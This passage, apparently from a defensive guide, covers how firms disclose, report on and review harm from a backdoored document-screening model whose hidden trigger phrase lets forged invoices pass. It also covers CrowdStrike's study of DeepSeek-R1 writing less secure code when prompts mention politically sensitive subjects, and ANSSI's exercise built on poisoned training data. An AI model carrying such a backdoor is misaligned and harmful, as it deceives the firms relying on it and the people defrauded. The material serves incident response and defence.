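Firms have already lost the use of a shared model at almost the same time. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude in their defence work within days of the Pentagon's ban. In June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. The model returned on 1 July with a cap on the use included in subscriptions, and Anthropic linked its permanent return to having enough computing capacity (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* (2026)). Neither report measures how well rival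 services coped with the extra demand.

Firms could reduce the rush to substitutes by first stopping the model in payment systems and leaving low-risk drafting assistants on. Supervisors could ask in advance which substitute each firm plans to use. If most firms name the same one, it could be in short supply on the day of the switch, and most firms would then depend on a single model again.

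## Disclosing the compromise and notifying those affected

Once Cedar Insurance has shown that a phrase controls the screening model's answers, other users of the model urgently need to know, but other forgers could exploit the same information. Cedar has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail, and the law sets some of the deadlines.

### Who tells whom

Security specialists normally use coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw learn of it before the public does, and everyone involved keeps it confidential for an agreed period called an embargo. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process as a loop in which those who know of the flaw repeatedly decide what to do about it and whom to tell next, until no actions or notifications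 remain.

The international standards mostly cover one researcher reporting to one company. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, covers flaws that affect many companies at once. In its terms, Cedar is the finder, the model's developer is the upstream vendor, and Cedar's supplier and Elm Insurance's software company are downstream vendors. Its list of roles does not include a model hub, but a hub can put a warning on the model's page and contact the accounts that published copies.

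FIRST describes a common failure in which the finder reports to one vendor and other vendors with the same component never hear of it. Cedar could easily cause this, because it deals only with the supplier of its fine-tune. The supplier should then tell the developer, or one of them should bring in a coordinator, a neutral body that traces and contacts other vendors.

A coordinator is also useful if someone at the developer planted the backdoor or an intruder is reading the staff's email, because a report sent to the developer might warn the attacker. For this reason, Freund reported the xz Utils backdoor to Linux distributors instead of the project.

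*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, and only three accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but most record only the model's name in a standard way. To fix a flaw, developers also need to know the version and whether the finder used the model directly or inside another product. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

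FLARE-AI, the reporting system the team built, turns one form into a machine-readable report that the finder can send to many recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Longpre and colleagues have not yet addressed flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, so Cedar would still have to explain that other copies of the model may be compromised. They also have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster.

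The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, also gives companies a voluntary way to report a compromise to the US government. It draws on two exercises described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Its checklist covers what to share, such as how the company found the problem and which systems it affects, so that CISA can warn others. Longpre and colleagues still cited the January 2025 edition in June 2026. Companies sharing this information have relied on legal protections in a 2015 statute, which Congress let lapse in October 2025 and then renewed only temporarily. Their lawyers should check that the statute is in force before the companies send anything sensitive.

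### When there is no fix to wait for

An embargo usually ends when a patch is ready, which worked for the diffusers flaws. But to remove a backdoor from the weights, the developer may need months to retrain the model and may be unable to show that the new one is clean.

CERT/CC has already handled a flaw that nobody was in a position to fix. It warned that specially altered inputs could fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, but it could not tell which products used such classifiers or who had built them. A compromised model has a developer who could supply a fix, unless that developer has closed down. When a vendor does not fix a flaw, FIRST advises the vendor to explain why publicly and suggests listing supported alternatives.

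Firms can protect themselves without a fix by stopping or restricting their use of the model. The embargo therefore needs to last only long enough for tasks such as copying evidence, identifying the affected versions and arranging substitutes. A fixed publication date works better for this than a promise to publish when the fix is ready.

FIRST also describes a middle course between secrecy and full publication. A vendor or finder announces the name of the product, the worst that could happen and where later advice will appear, but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, did this on 28 April 2016, when it announced that fixes for several serious flaws would come out on 3 May. For the screening model, the notice could leave out any mention of a phrase and still name the affected versions and tell firms to save their files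 and logs and have people check valuable documents.

Public notice is also the only way to reach owners whom nobody can identify. The hosting provider can email Alder Bank, and the hub can contact accounts that published recorded derivatives, but nobody knows to contact a company that downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them privately. FIRST recommends that vendors set up contacts with downstream companies before anything goes wrong, but for a model that anyone can download, those contacts will always be incomplete.

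Users can be left exposed if a developer releases a retrained model quietly to avoid publicity. An OpenSSL release in June 2015 had this effect by accident, because it fixed a flaw that nobody recognised as a security problem until May 2016. According to FIRST, vendors who had adopted the whole release were protected eleven months before those who applied only labelled security fixes. A firm that pins its model version, as security researchers advise, would miss a quiet replacement.

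### A vulnerability number for a set of weights

Software flaws usually get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives firms and their scanning tools a common way to refer to each flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explored, as a thought experiment, what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers too. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that flaws in models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised process.

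The chip company NVIDIA argues that giving an individual model a CVE number is usually a mistake. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and NVIDIA places the real weaknesses in the software that loads and uses the weights. This describes the diffusers flaws well, which did get CVE numbers, but it describes a planted backdoor less well. The xz backdoor got a CVE number although it was sabotage, and someone who alters a model's weights damages its integrity in much the same way. CERT/CC expects to issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI.

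Cedar could not tell from a CVE number alone whether its fine-tune is affected. A CVE entry has to identify the products that have the flaw, and a list of file hashes would cover Birch Bank's download but none of the altered copies. FIRST recommends that vendors use one number for the same flaw in unmodified code, but when the code differs, one flaw can receive many numbers. The httpoxy flaw, first discovered in 2001, received 14 in 2016 because it affected many separate programs. A flaw in a popular model could need far more, since the model could have thousands of descendants.

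One workable arrangement would give the original compromise a single identifier and mark each known descendant model as affected, unaffected or under investigation, categories that software suppliers already use in a format called VEX. Most fine-tunes would start as "under investigation", because someone would have to test whether the backdoor survived in each. No such scheme has been agreed. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that in July participants found gaps in identifiers and in matching flaws to products, but reached no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes.

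### Whether to publish the trigger

If Birch knows the phrase, it can search a year of documents for it and filter new ones, rather than rereading the documents or guessing. But anyone else who learns the phrase can print it on an invoice.

The dispute over publishing triggers is mainly about phrases and images hidden in a model's weights. Publishing a trigger that is a date gives other criminals little, because they cannot normally choose the date that a firm's software passes to the model. If the backdoor is in a chat template, anyone with the file can already read the trigger.

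Suppose one forger gets one invoice a day past each of 200 firms. After someone publishes the phrase, 180 firms filter it out and 20 do nothing, perhaps because they don't know they have the model. The forger's total falls from 200 a day to 20. Publication would increase the total only if more than nine equally active forgers joined in. If 100 firms did nothing, two new forgers would be enough. The earlier warning matters because it reduces the number of firms still exposed when the phrase comes out.

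If nobody has used the backdoor yet, publishing its existence could lead to forgeries that would not otherwise happen. There is then a much stronger case for getting firms to stop using the model before publishing.

A coordinator could share the phrase privately with firms that have the model, but it could leak. If each of 200 firms independently had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given week, the chance of at least one leak that week would be about 87%.

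Another possibility is to publish a hash of the phrase and the number of words in it. Each firm could then hash every run of that many words in its archive and look for a match, without being told the phrase. This search would miss misspelt or badly scanned copies. An outsider could also discover the phrase if it appeared on the public web, by hashing all the phrases there until one matched. An unremarkable phrase, like the screening model's, might well appear there.

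### Publishing early or late

The main argument for early publication is that the attacker already knows about the backdoor and the victims don't. FIRST recommends a reasonable embargo when there is no clear evidence of prior disclosure or active exploitation. Cedar's forged invoices are evidence of active exploitation, so the recommendation does not support a long delay here. It would apply to a researcher who found the backdoor while it was dormant.

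Supporters of delay can reply that one forger knowing the phrase is very different from every forger knowing it. They can also point to established practice. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends that finders do their best to give vendors a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. In a survey of about 400 researchers that FIRST cites, 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything at once. But these practices developed around software, where the delay usually produces a patch.

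Publicity may also prompt the attacker to delete evidence or to send as many forgeries as possible before firms react. This is a good reason to delay disclosure for a day or two while investigators copy logs. The reason is weaker after that, because an attacker whose forgeries have stopped working will suspect that somebody has found the backdoor.

An early announcement of sabotage might also be wrong. If the fault turns out to be an ordinary defect, the accusation will have harmed the developer, and firms may have rushed needlessly to the same substitute. But waiting for certainty could mean waiting indefinitely, because tests of the model may not show whether the fault was deliberate. The first notice can instead keep to what investigators have confirmed, which is that certain versions wrongly accept some forged documents and that nobody yet knows why.

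On balance, the warning and the trigger phrase should come out separately. The warning can be public within days. The phrase can follow once most known users have stopped using the model or started filtering it, or immediately if criminals are already sharing the phrase.

### Who must report, and when

Legal deadlines apply whatever the parties have agreed, so an embargo has to allow confidential reports to the authorities. The table gives the main duties as of December 2026. The last column assumes that somebody has found the backdoor but knows of no case in which it was used or caused harm.

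| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Report a dormant backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update 72 hours after the first report; a final report a month after the update | National financial supervisor | Probably not, though firms may report a significant threat voluntarily |
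| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), exploited flaws | Makers of products with digital elements | Learning that an attacker has exploited a flaw in the product | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents | The same makers | Learning of a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report a month later | The same bodies | Possibly, because an incident *capable* of causing harm can count |
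| NIS2 (EU) | Essential and important services, such as energy firms, hospitals and cloud providers | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report a month later | National response team or authority | Possibly, for the same reason |
| AI Act (EU), high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Learning of a serious incident; they must report once they establish a likely link to the system | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No |
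| AI Act and its code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | Possibly, if it came from a serious breach |
| US bank incident rule | Banks | Determining that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's federal regulator | Probably not, because the rule requires actual harm to a system or its data |
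| US bank incident rule, suppliers | Companies that provide services to banks | Determining that an incident has disrupted or degraded the service, or is likely to, for at least four hours | As soon as possible | Affected banks | Probably not |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Firms covered by CISA's final rule | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, once the final rule is in effect | CISA | Probably not |
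| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Generally no, because altered weights count only if they lead to death or injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | State office within the Department of Financial Services | No duty yet; afterwards generally no, as in California |

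Most of these duties apply only after harm has happened. The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 are the main exceptions, but a firm would still have to decide whether a dormant backdoor was an "incident" and serious enough to report. Authorities have little experience applying either law to a model's weights.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Elm's claims software is clearly a product under the Act. Weights published by themselves may not be covered, because the Act defines software as computer code and mostly exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. A national response team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries while coordinated disclosure is under way, which reduces the conflict between the 24-hour reporting deadline and an embargo.

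The AI Act row for high-risk systems matters little for now, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until at least 2 December 2027. The code of practice binds only developers who signed it. A modest document-screening model would probably fall outside the code and both state laws, which concern models trained with enormous computing power. A firm should check whether CISA's final rule has taken effect before treating CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline as binding.

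Some rules also require firms to tell the people affected. Under DORA, a financial firm must inform clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to inform affected users. If the backdoor exposed personal data, EU data protection law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for telling the data protection authority.

### The clocks in a dated example

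Suppose the attacker altered the screening model in January 2026, the first forgery got through that November, and Cedar discovers the pattern in April 2027. Suppose also that the rules have not changed, except that the RAISE Act has taken effect. Cedar is an Irish insurer, Elm a French insurer, Birch a German bank and Alder an American bank.

| 2027 | What happens | What the firm must report |
|---|---|---|
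| Tuesday 6 April, 10:00 | Cedar's investigator notices that several forgeries share a phrase | Nothing yet, but Cedar must assess how serious the incident is |
| Thursday 8 April, 16:00 | Tests show that the phrase controls the model; losses reach €140,000 and Cedar classifies the incident as major | First DORA report by 20:00 |
| Friday 9 April | A coordinator warns Birch, which confirms the backdoor but finds no forgeries | Probably nothing; Birch may report voluntarily |
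| Monday 12 April, 09:00 | Elm's vendor confirms that a forged claim got through its product | The vendor's early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday |
| Wednesday 14 April, 11:00 | Alder determines that forged loan applications have materially disrupted its lending | Report to its federal regulator by 23:00 on Thursday |
| Friday 16 April, 14:00 | The developer finds that an intruder altered the weights | If the model counts as a product, an early warning by 14:00 on Saturday and a fuller notification by 14:00 on Monday |

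Cedar's incident is major under DORA because it affects a critical service and passes two thresholds. It has lasted more than 24 hours, since the backdoor has been active since November, and it has cost more than €100,000. Even if each forgery were too small to count as major alone, Cedar might have to report them together, because DORA's rules combine repeated incidents with the same cause. If Cedar sent its first report at 19:00 on Thursday, its update would be due at 19:00 on Sunday, though insurers can usually wait until noon on Monday.

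Elm has to make its own decision under DORA, separate from its vendor's report. The developer would not have to report to California or New York, because nobody was injured and its model is too small. By the time Alder reports, Cedar's supervisor has known about the compromise for almost a week. A public warning on 9 April would have given Alder several more days to stop the model.

If a researcher had found the backdoor in October 2026, before the first forgery, probably none of the banks or insurers would have had to report it. Elm's vendor and the developer would have had a day to decide whether it was a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act. If they decided it was not, Birch would have learned of the backdoor only if somebody chose to tell it.

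## Reviewing past decisions and code

After Alder Bank has replaced the model and reported the incident, the forged loan application it accepted in December is still on its books. A retrospective review is a search through past decisions, documents or code for harm done by a model later found to be compromised. It can take far longer than replacing the model, and a firm that kept poor records may never finish it.

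### From the period of exposure to compensation

The firm first determines the period of exposure, which starts when it first used any affected version and ends when nobody relies on the model's answers any more. This period can be longer than the dwell time. Until investigators know when the tampering happened, the firm should assume that every version it used was affected. It can leave out cases in which staff made a final decision before the model's answer arrived.

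It then lists every output that the model influenced, directly or indirectly. At Alder, a loan officer may have glanced at the "accept" mark before approving a loan, and another department may have copied the mark into a customer's file. Accepted documents may also have become training examples for another model. A search for decisions that the model made by itself would miss all of these.

Ranking cases by possible harm determines who gets help first. The firm has already lost the money it paid on a large invoice last year, so another week's delay makes little difference. A small loan taken out in a stranger's name may be more urgent, because debt collectors could be pursuing that person now.

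Someone then decides each case again without seeing the model's answer, using evidence the model did not produce. For an invoice, this could mean phoning the hospital that supposedly sent it. The same model's summary of the claim is not independent evidence.

Corrections have to reach everyone who acted on the wrong answer. Alder would need to cancel the forged loan, stop the debt collectors and ask credit agencies to delete the record. Compensation should cover losses beyond the payments Alder took, such as those a person suffered because another bank saw the false debt and refused them a mortgage. Many victims will not know what happened until Alder tells them, which the law may require it to do.

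### The records a review needs

| Record | What reviewers use it for | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with hashes of the weights, adapter and template | Working out which outputs came from an affected version | Check download logs, backups and supplier invoices; otherwise assume the longest possible exposure |
| Full input, including standing instructions and any text the software added | Searching for the trigger and running the case again | Look in email and payment archives, or ask the sender for another copy |
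| Output | Seeing what the model decided | Infer it from what happened next: a claim paid with no reviewer's name was probably an "accept" |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the model used | Reproducing the answer | Restore old configuration files, or run the case several times with likely settings |
| Human changes | Separating the model's decisions from those of staff | Check document histories and ask the staff; otherwise treat the decision as the model's |

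Each record also needs the time and a case number that connects it to the final decision. Without the number, a firm could find a suspicious answer and not know whose loan it affected. The firm should also keep copies of the logs where the model's own system cannot change them, in case an intruder edits the originals.

Storage is seldom a good reason to delete the records early. If Birch Bank screens 50,000 documents a day and each takes up 200 kilobytes, a year of them would fit on a single four-terabyte disk. Privacy is a better reason, because European data protection law does not let firms keep personal data longer than they need it. But Alder's dwell time was thirteen months, so a rule that deletes everything after twelve months would have destroyed the earliest evidence before anyone looked for it. A firm could keep the full records of high-value decisions longer than the rest and write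 down its reasons.

### How much a random sample can rule out

Suppose Elm Insurance's software accepted 2 million claims while it was exposed. Nobody knows the trigger yet, so Elm rereads a random sample. If a share *r* of the decisions is altered, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no altered decisions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*.

If reviewers check about 30,000 randomly chosen claims and find no altered decisions, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1 in 10,000 decisions was altered. At that rate, 2 million claims could still include 200 altered decisions. Checking the sample at three minutes a claim would take ten people about four weeks.

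The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every altered decision they read. If they recognise only half, Elm must double the sample to about 60,000. In general, if reviewers recognise a share *d* of altered decisions, the sample must be about 3/(*r* × *d*). Elm can estimate *d* by secretly adding known altered decisions to the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch, though the attacker's alterations may be harder to recognise.

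The table gives the sample that would have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered decision, to the nearest 10,000.

| Altered decisions among 2 million | Sample if reviewers recognise all of them | Sample if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 520,000 | 1,040,000 |
| 1 | 1,900,000 | Not possible |

A random sample can rule out frequent misbehaviour but is likely to miss a careful attacker. Suppose Birch's model accepted 18 million documents in 400 days. If ten forgeries a day got through from day 31, there would be 3,700, and a sample of 30,000 documents would almost certainly include at least one. If one forgery a week got through from the first day, there would be 57, and the same sample would have a 9% chance of including any.

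Elm can improve its chances of finding forgeries by sampling where it expects fraud. Suppose eight of ten forged claims are among the 100,000 claims paid into newly opened bank accounts. Reading 30,000 claims from that group gives a 94% chance of finding at least one forgery, compared with 14% if Elm spreads the same effort over all 2 million. But if the attacker used old accounts, Elm would find nothing and might draw the wrong conclusion. Elm should therefore draw some of the sample at random from the whole archive, and apply the 3/*r* rule only to that random part.

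### Searching for a known trigger

Reviewing past claims gets much easier once somebody identifies the trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in 300 of Elm's 2 million claims, one person can read all 300 in two days. Elm also no longer has to estimate what a sample missed, because the search covers the whole archive.

Some of the 300 claims may be genuine, because honest documents can contain the phrase too. Elm's vendor could run each claim through an isolated copy of the suspect model, once as submitted and once with the phrase removed. If the answer changes from "accept" to "refer to a person", the backdoor probably caused the acceptance. Somebody still has to establish whether the claim was genuine. For a hosted model, the test works only if the provider kept the affected version.

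The search fails when the archive doesn't contain the text the model received. A firm may have kept only the amount and the payee, or the scanning software may have misread the phrase. Close variants of the trigger can also activate some backdoors, and an exact search will miss them. The model might also contain a second backdoor with a different phrase. If the trigger is the length of a conversation or something in the standing instructions, searching the customers' documents won't find it.

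### Replaying cases through an independent model

Before anyone knows the trigger, Elm can run the old claims through an unrelated model and read the ones where the two models disagree. Rerunning them through the suspect model would only repeat its wrong answers.

Suppose 200 of the 2 million decisions are altered and the independent model disagrees with 180 of them. It also disagrees with 40,000 others because the two models make different mistakes. Elm would then have 40,180 claims to read, including the 180 altered ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about four altered claims. Once reviewers saw a few altered claims, they might notice the shared phrase and search for it.

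The method depends on the second model being independent. If both models were built from the same base model or trained on the same poisoned text, the second may give the same wrong answer. A well-made forgery could also fool a model that has no backdoor. Elm would miss 20 of the altered decisions in this example, and in a real review it would not know how many it had missed, so agreement between the models is weak evidence that any one claim was genuine. Replay also requires the original inputs, and sending them to another company's model may require the customers' permission or a new contract.

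### Finding and replacing code the model wrote

The compromised model could instead be a coding assistant that Birch's programmers use. Unlike a wrong decision about an invoice, which happens once, a flaw in a payment program can do harm every time the program runs, even after Birch has switched the assistant off.

Birch has to work out which code the assistant wrote. Logs of the assistant's use may help, and some assistants label the changes they make. But programmers also paste in suggestions and edit them, which leaves no label, and coding style is poor evidence of who wrote a few lines. Where the records are incomplete, Birch should review everything its teams changed while they had access to the assistant, starting with code that handles passwords, payments and customers' data.

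Birch can test code today without knowing the trigger or having the original request, which it can't do with old decisions. Automated scanners can look for common flaws, and specialists can try to break in. Birch first needs to replace any tests the assistant wrote, because they may not catch a flaw the assistant introduced. A test checks only what its author thought of, so people still need to read the code for unusual flaws.

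For the most sensitive programs, Birch may prefer to rebuild from a trusted point. It would go back to the last version from before the assistant arrived and add later changes one at a time, after someone has reviewed or rewritten each. This could take months of work. It could also bring back security flaws that Birch had since fixed, so Birch must add those fixes before using the program again. If the assistant could edit the build system, Birch must rebuild that too. Otherwise, clean source code might still produce an altered program, as it did at SolarWinds.

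Removing the original flaw leaves any copies in place. A programmer may have reused the same twenty lines in another product, a customer may have installed that product, and another assistant may have learned from the code. Birch can search its own programs for similar code, but it has to tell customers to check theirs. If the code contained or exposed a password, Birch must replace the password as well as change the code.

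### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

A trigger that makes insecure code slightly more common is harder to review for than one that works every time. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025 by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an effect of this kind in DeepSeek-R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

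The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different versions of its standing instructions. Some versions added a customer, a place or both, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, though these details were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each combination of task and instructions five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model scored the security of each answer, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers.

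With no words added to the instructions, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a similar rate of 16% for a Western open-source model. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of about 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

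The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each version of the instructions had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 120 versions compared with the baseline, one or two might show a gap that large by chance. The evidence for a real effect is stronger because the increase recurred with several politically sensitive subjects. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was, unless the sensitive words themselves influenced the scores.

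In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger effects, so a firm that used only the smaller model would also need a review.

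CrowdStrike does not claim that anyone planted a backdoor. It says it lacks the information to explain the effect and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. One possibility it raises is that training the model to follow Chinese political rules unintentionally taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that it then behaved badly in general when they came up. It also stresses that the words do not produce insecure code every time.

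Of 1,000 pieces of code written with the Tibet instructions, about 272 (27.2%) would be vulnerable, but about 190 (19%) would have been vulnerable anyway. The firm could not tell from the code which 82 were vulnerable because of the Tibet wording, so it would have to fix all 272. Finding one flaw, or even 20, would not show that the wording had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a firm would need to test about 410 pieces of code written with the wording and 410 without it.

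### The Massachusetts drug-laboratory cases

There is no public review of a backdoored model's past decisions on this scale. The closest precedent may be the review of court cases that had relied for years on a chemist's false results.

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs at a Massachusetts state laboratory from 2003. In August 2012 she admitted that for two to three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. She had also turned some negative samples positive. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) puts the potential scope at more than 40,000 cases.

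Dookhan said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The court therefore ruled in 2014 that it would presume misconduct in a defendant's case if Dookhan had signed the test certificate as an analyst. Defendants seeking to withdraw a guilty plea still had to show that they probably would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. A firm with missing records could adopt a similar rule and treat a customer's case as affected unless it has evidence to the contrary.

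By December 2012, a task force had identified about 10,000 people who were in custody, awaiting trial, on probation or otherwise at immediate risk. The full list of cases took until May 2016. Prosecutors then counted 24,577 cases with convictions or similar outcomes, and the public defenders' analyst counted 24,391. The court did not try to settle the difference, because it faced the same problem with either figure.

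In September 2016 the prosecutors sent out about 21,000 letters, of which 5,767 came back undelivered. By late October, defendants had filed only 20 requests to reopen a case. The prosecutors said that many people did not want to revisit that part of their lives. The court blamed the letters, which came in an envelope from an unfamiliar claims company, did not mention the right to a lawyer and included a poor Spanish translation. Alder customers might also discard a similar letter about a "model integrity event".

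Lawyers for the defendants wanted the court to throw out all the convictions together. They argued that there were too few public defenders to handle thousands of separate cases, and that people had already waited more than four years. The prosecutors replied that individual review was fair and workable, and that throwing out convictions while leaving retrial possible would expose people to new trials they had not asked for.

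The court rejected blanket reversal in January 2017. It reasoned that prosecutors could often retest the drugs, so a fair new trial was still possible, and that blanket reversal would have treated people who had earlier won only a new trial worse than those who had done nothing. But prosecutors now had to act first. They had 90 days to go through every case and either dismiss it for good or certify that they could prove what the drug was without Dookhan's work. Only defendants in the remaining cases would get new letters, and those who couldn't afford a lawyer would get one for free.

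Justice Hines dissented, calling the deadlines unrealistic and the plan too dependent on the prosecutors' cooperation. Justice Lenk supported the plan but pointed out that the state had dealt with fewer than 2,000 cases in five years. Three months later, according to the court's announcement, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017), the prosecutors had met the deadlines and the court dismissed 21,587 cases. Hines was wrong about the deadlines, but the result was close to the blanket reversal she had wanted. The prosecutors could have dismissed these cases all along, but under the plan they now had to do work to leave a conviction in place.

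Reversing every decision makes sense when the decisions went against people. If Alder's model had wrongly refused loans, the bank could invite every refused applicant to apply again. The screening model's errors are claims it wrongly approved, and cancelling every approval would stop payments to thousands of honest claimants to catch a few forgers. Elm would do better to reverse only the approvals it cannot support with independent evidence, after giving the claimant a chance to provide some.

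A second Massachusetts scandal ended differently. Sonja Farak, a chemist at another state laboratory, stole drugs she was supposed to test. Prosecutors first assumed the thefts had lasted about six months, but she had been taking drugs from the laboratory's own supplies since 2004 or 2005. In 2018 the court dismissed the affected convictions as a group, including those based on her colleagues' tests from 2009 onwards. The lawyer Daniel Marx, in *CPCS v. AG* (2019), calls this remedy unprecedented and links it to intentional misconduct by prosecutors, two of whom had withheld evidence of how long the thefts had lasted. A firm that underestimates how long it was exposed could correct an honest mistake, but if it had hidden the evidence, it would find case-by-case review much harder to defend.

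Repayment took longer still. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that took part in the litigation, reports that the state's Attorney General agreed to a "global remedy" for refunds. Under the settlement, about 31,000 people from the two scandals would share some $14 million, with a minimum of $150 each (New England Public Media, 2022), or about $450 on average. In August 2022, eleven years after the first allegations against Dookhan, officials were still notifying them (WBUR, 2022). The money refunded fees and fines but did not compensate people for the convictions themselves (ABC 17 News, *Massachusetts agrees to settlement for thousands of people who were wrongfully convicted*). The New Bedford Light put the total cost of redress at more than $40 million if a judge approved the settlement, so refunds would make up about a third of it.

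## Exercises that have used a compromised AI model

The most detailed public record of an exercise with a compromised AI model comes from France. In February 2025, about 200 professionals worked through a scenario in which an attacker had poisoned the model used to monitor an airport's security cameras. CISA ran two AI exercises in the United States in 2024 but has published much less about them. According to public descriptions, later financial-sector exercises involved other kinds of attack.

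### The French exercise of February 2025

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, held the exercise on 11 February 2025, the second day of an international AI summit in Paris. It wanted to bring AI and security specialists together because it thought they did not cooperate enough. According to its lessons report, *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers. The organisers spread the different kinds of expert evenly across several crisis rooms, each run by one facilitator who knew crisis management and another who knew AI security.

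The story centres on NeuralForge, a fictional AI supplier. NeuralForge publishes Alfred, a free office assistant that summarises emails, searches documents and can send messages for its user. It also sells proprietary models adapted to particular customers. NovaTrade Capital, a trading firm, uses Alfred. Northgate International Airport uses one of the proprietary models to spot abandoned parcels, suspicious behaviour and armed people in its camera footage.

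ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing for facilitators, places the first steps of the attack in "concealed time", before play and without the players' knowledge. During that time, an attacker working for a state broke into NeuralForge, moved through its network and poisoned training data so that a certain symbol would act as a trigger.

ANSSI has published the full script as *Situation Information file & guiding questions*. The table gives only the day of each event because the script's times for Day 6 are out of order.

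| Real time | Day in the story | What the players learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 pm | 1 | A researcher finds that attackers can use Alfred to steal data |
| 2:50 pm | 1 | NovaTrade realises that the flaw affects it |
| 3:00 pm | 2 | French, German and American agencies issue an alert |
| 3:10 pm | 2 | NovaTrade confirms that somebody has exploited the flaw |
| 3:25 pm | 3 | NovaTrade employees receive blackmail emails |
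| 3:35 pm | 3 | NeuralForge investigates Alfred and begins checking its other products |
| 3:50 pm | 4 | Stolen documents appear online, and the press finds the airport on NeuralForge's client list |
| 4:00 pm | 5 | The airport says it does not use Alfred |
| 4:15 pm | 6 | The airport's video system raises an abnormal number of false alarms |
| 4:25 pm | 6 | The system detects armed people and automatically orders an evacuation, but nobody is armed |
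| 4:30 pm | 6 | The airport's security team sees people on camera waving strange symbols just before the evacuation |
| 4:40 pm | 6 | NeuralForge blames one poisoned training dataset for the problems in both products |

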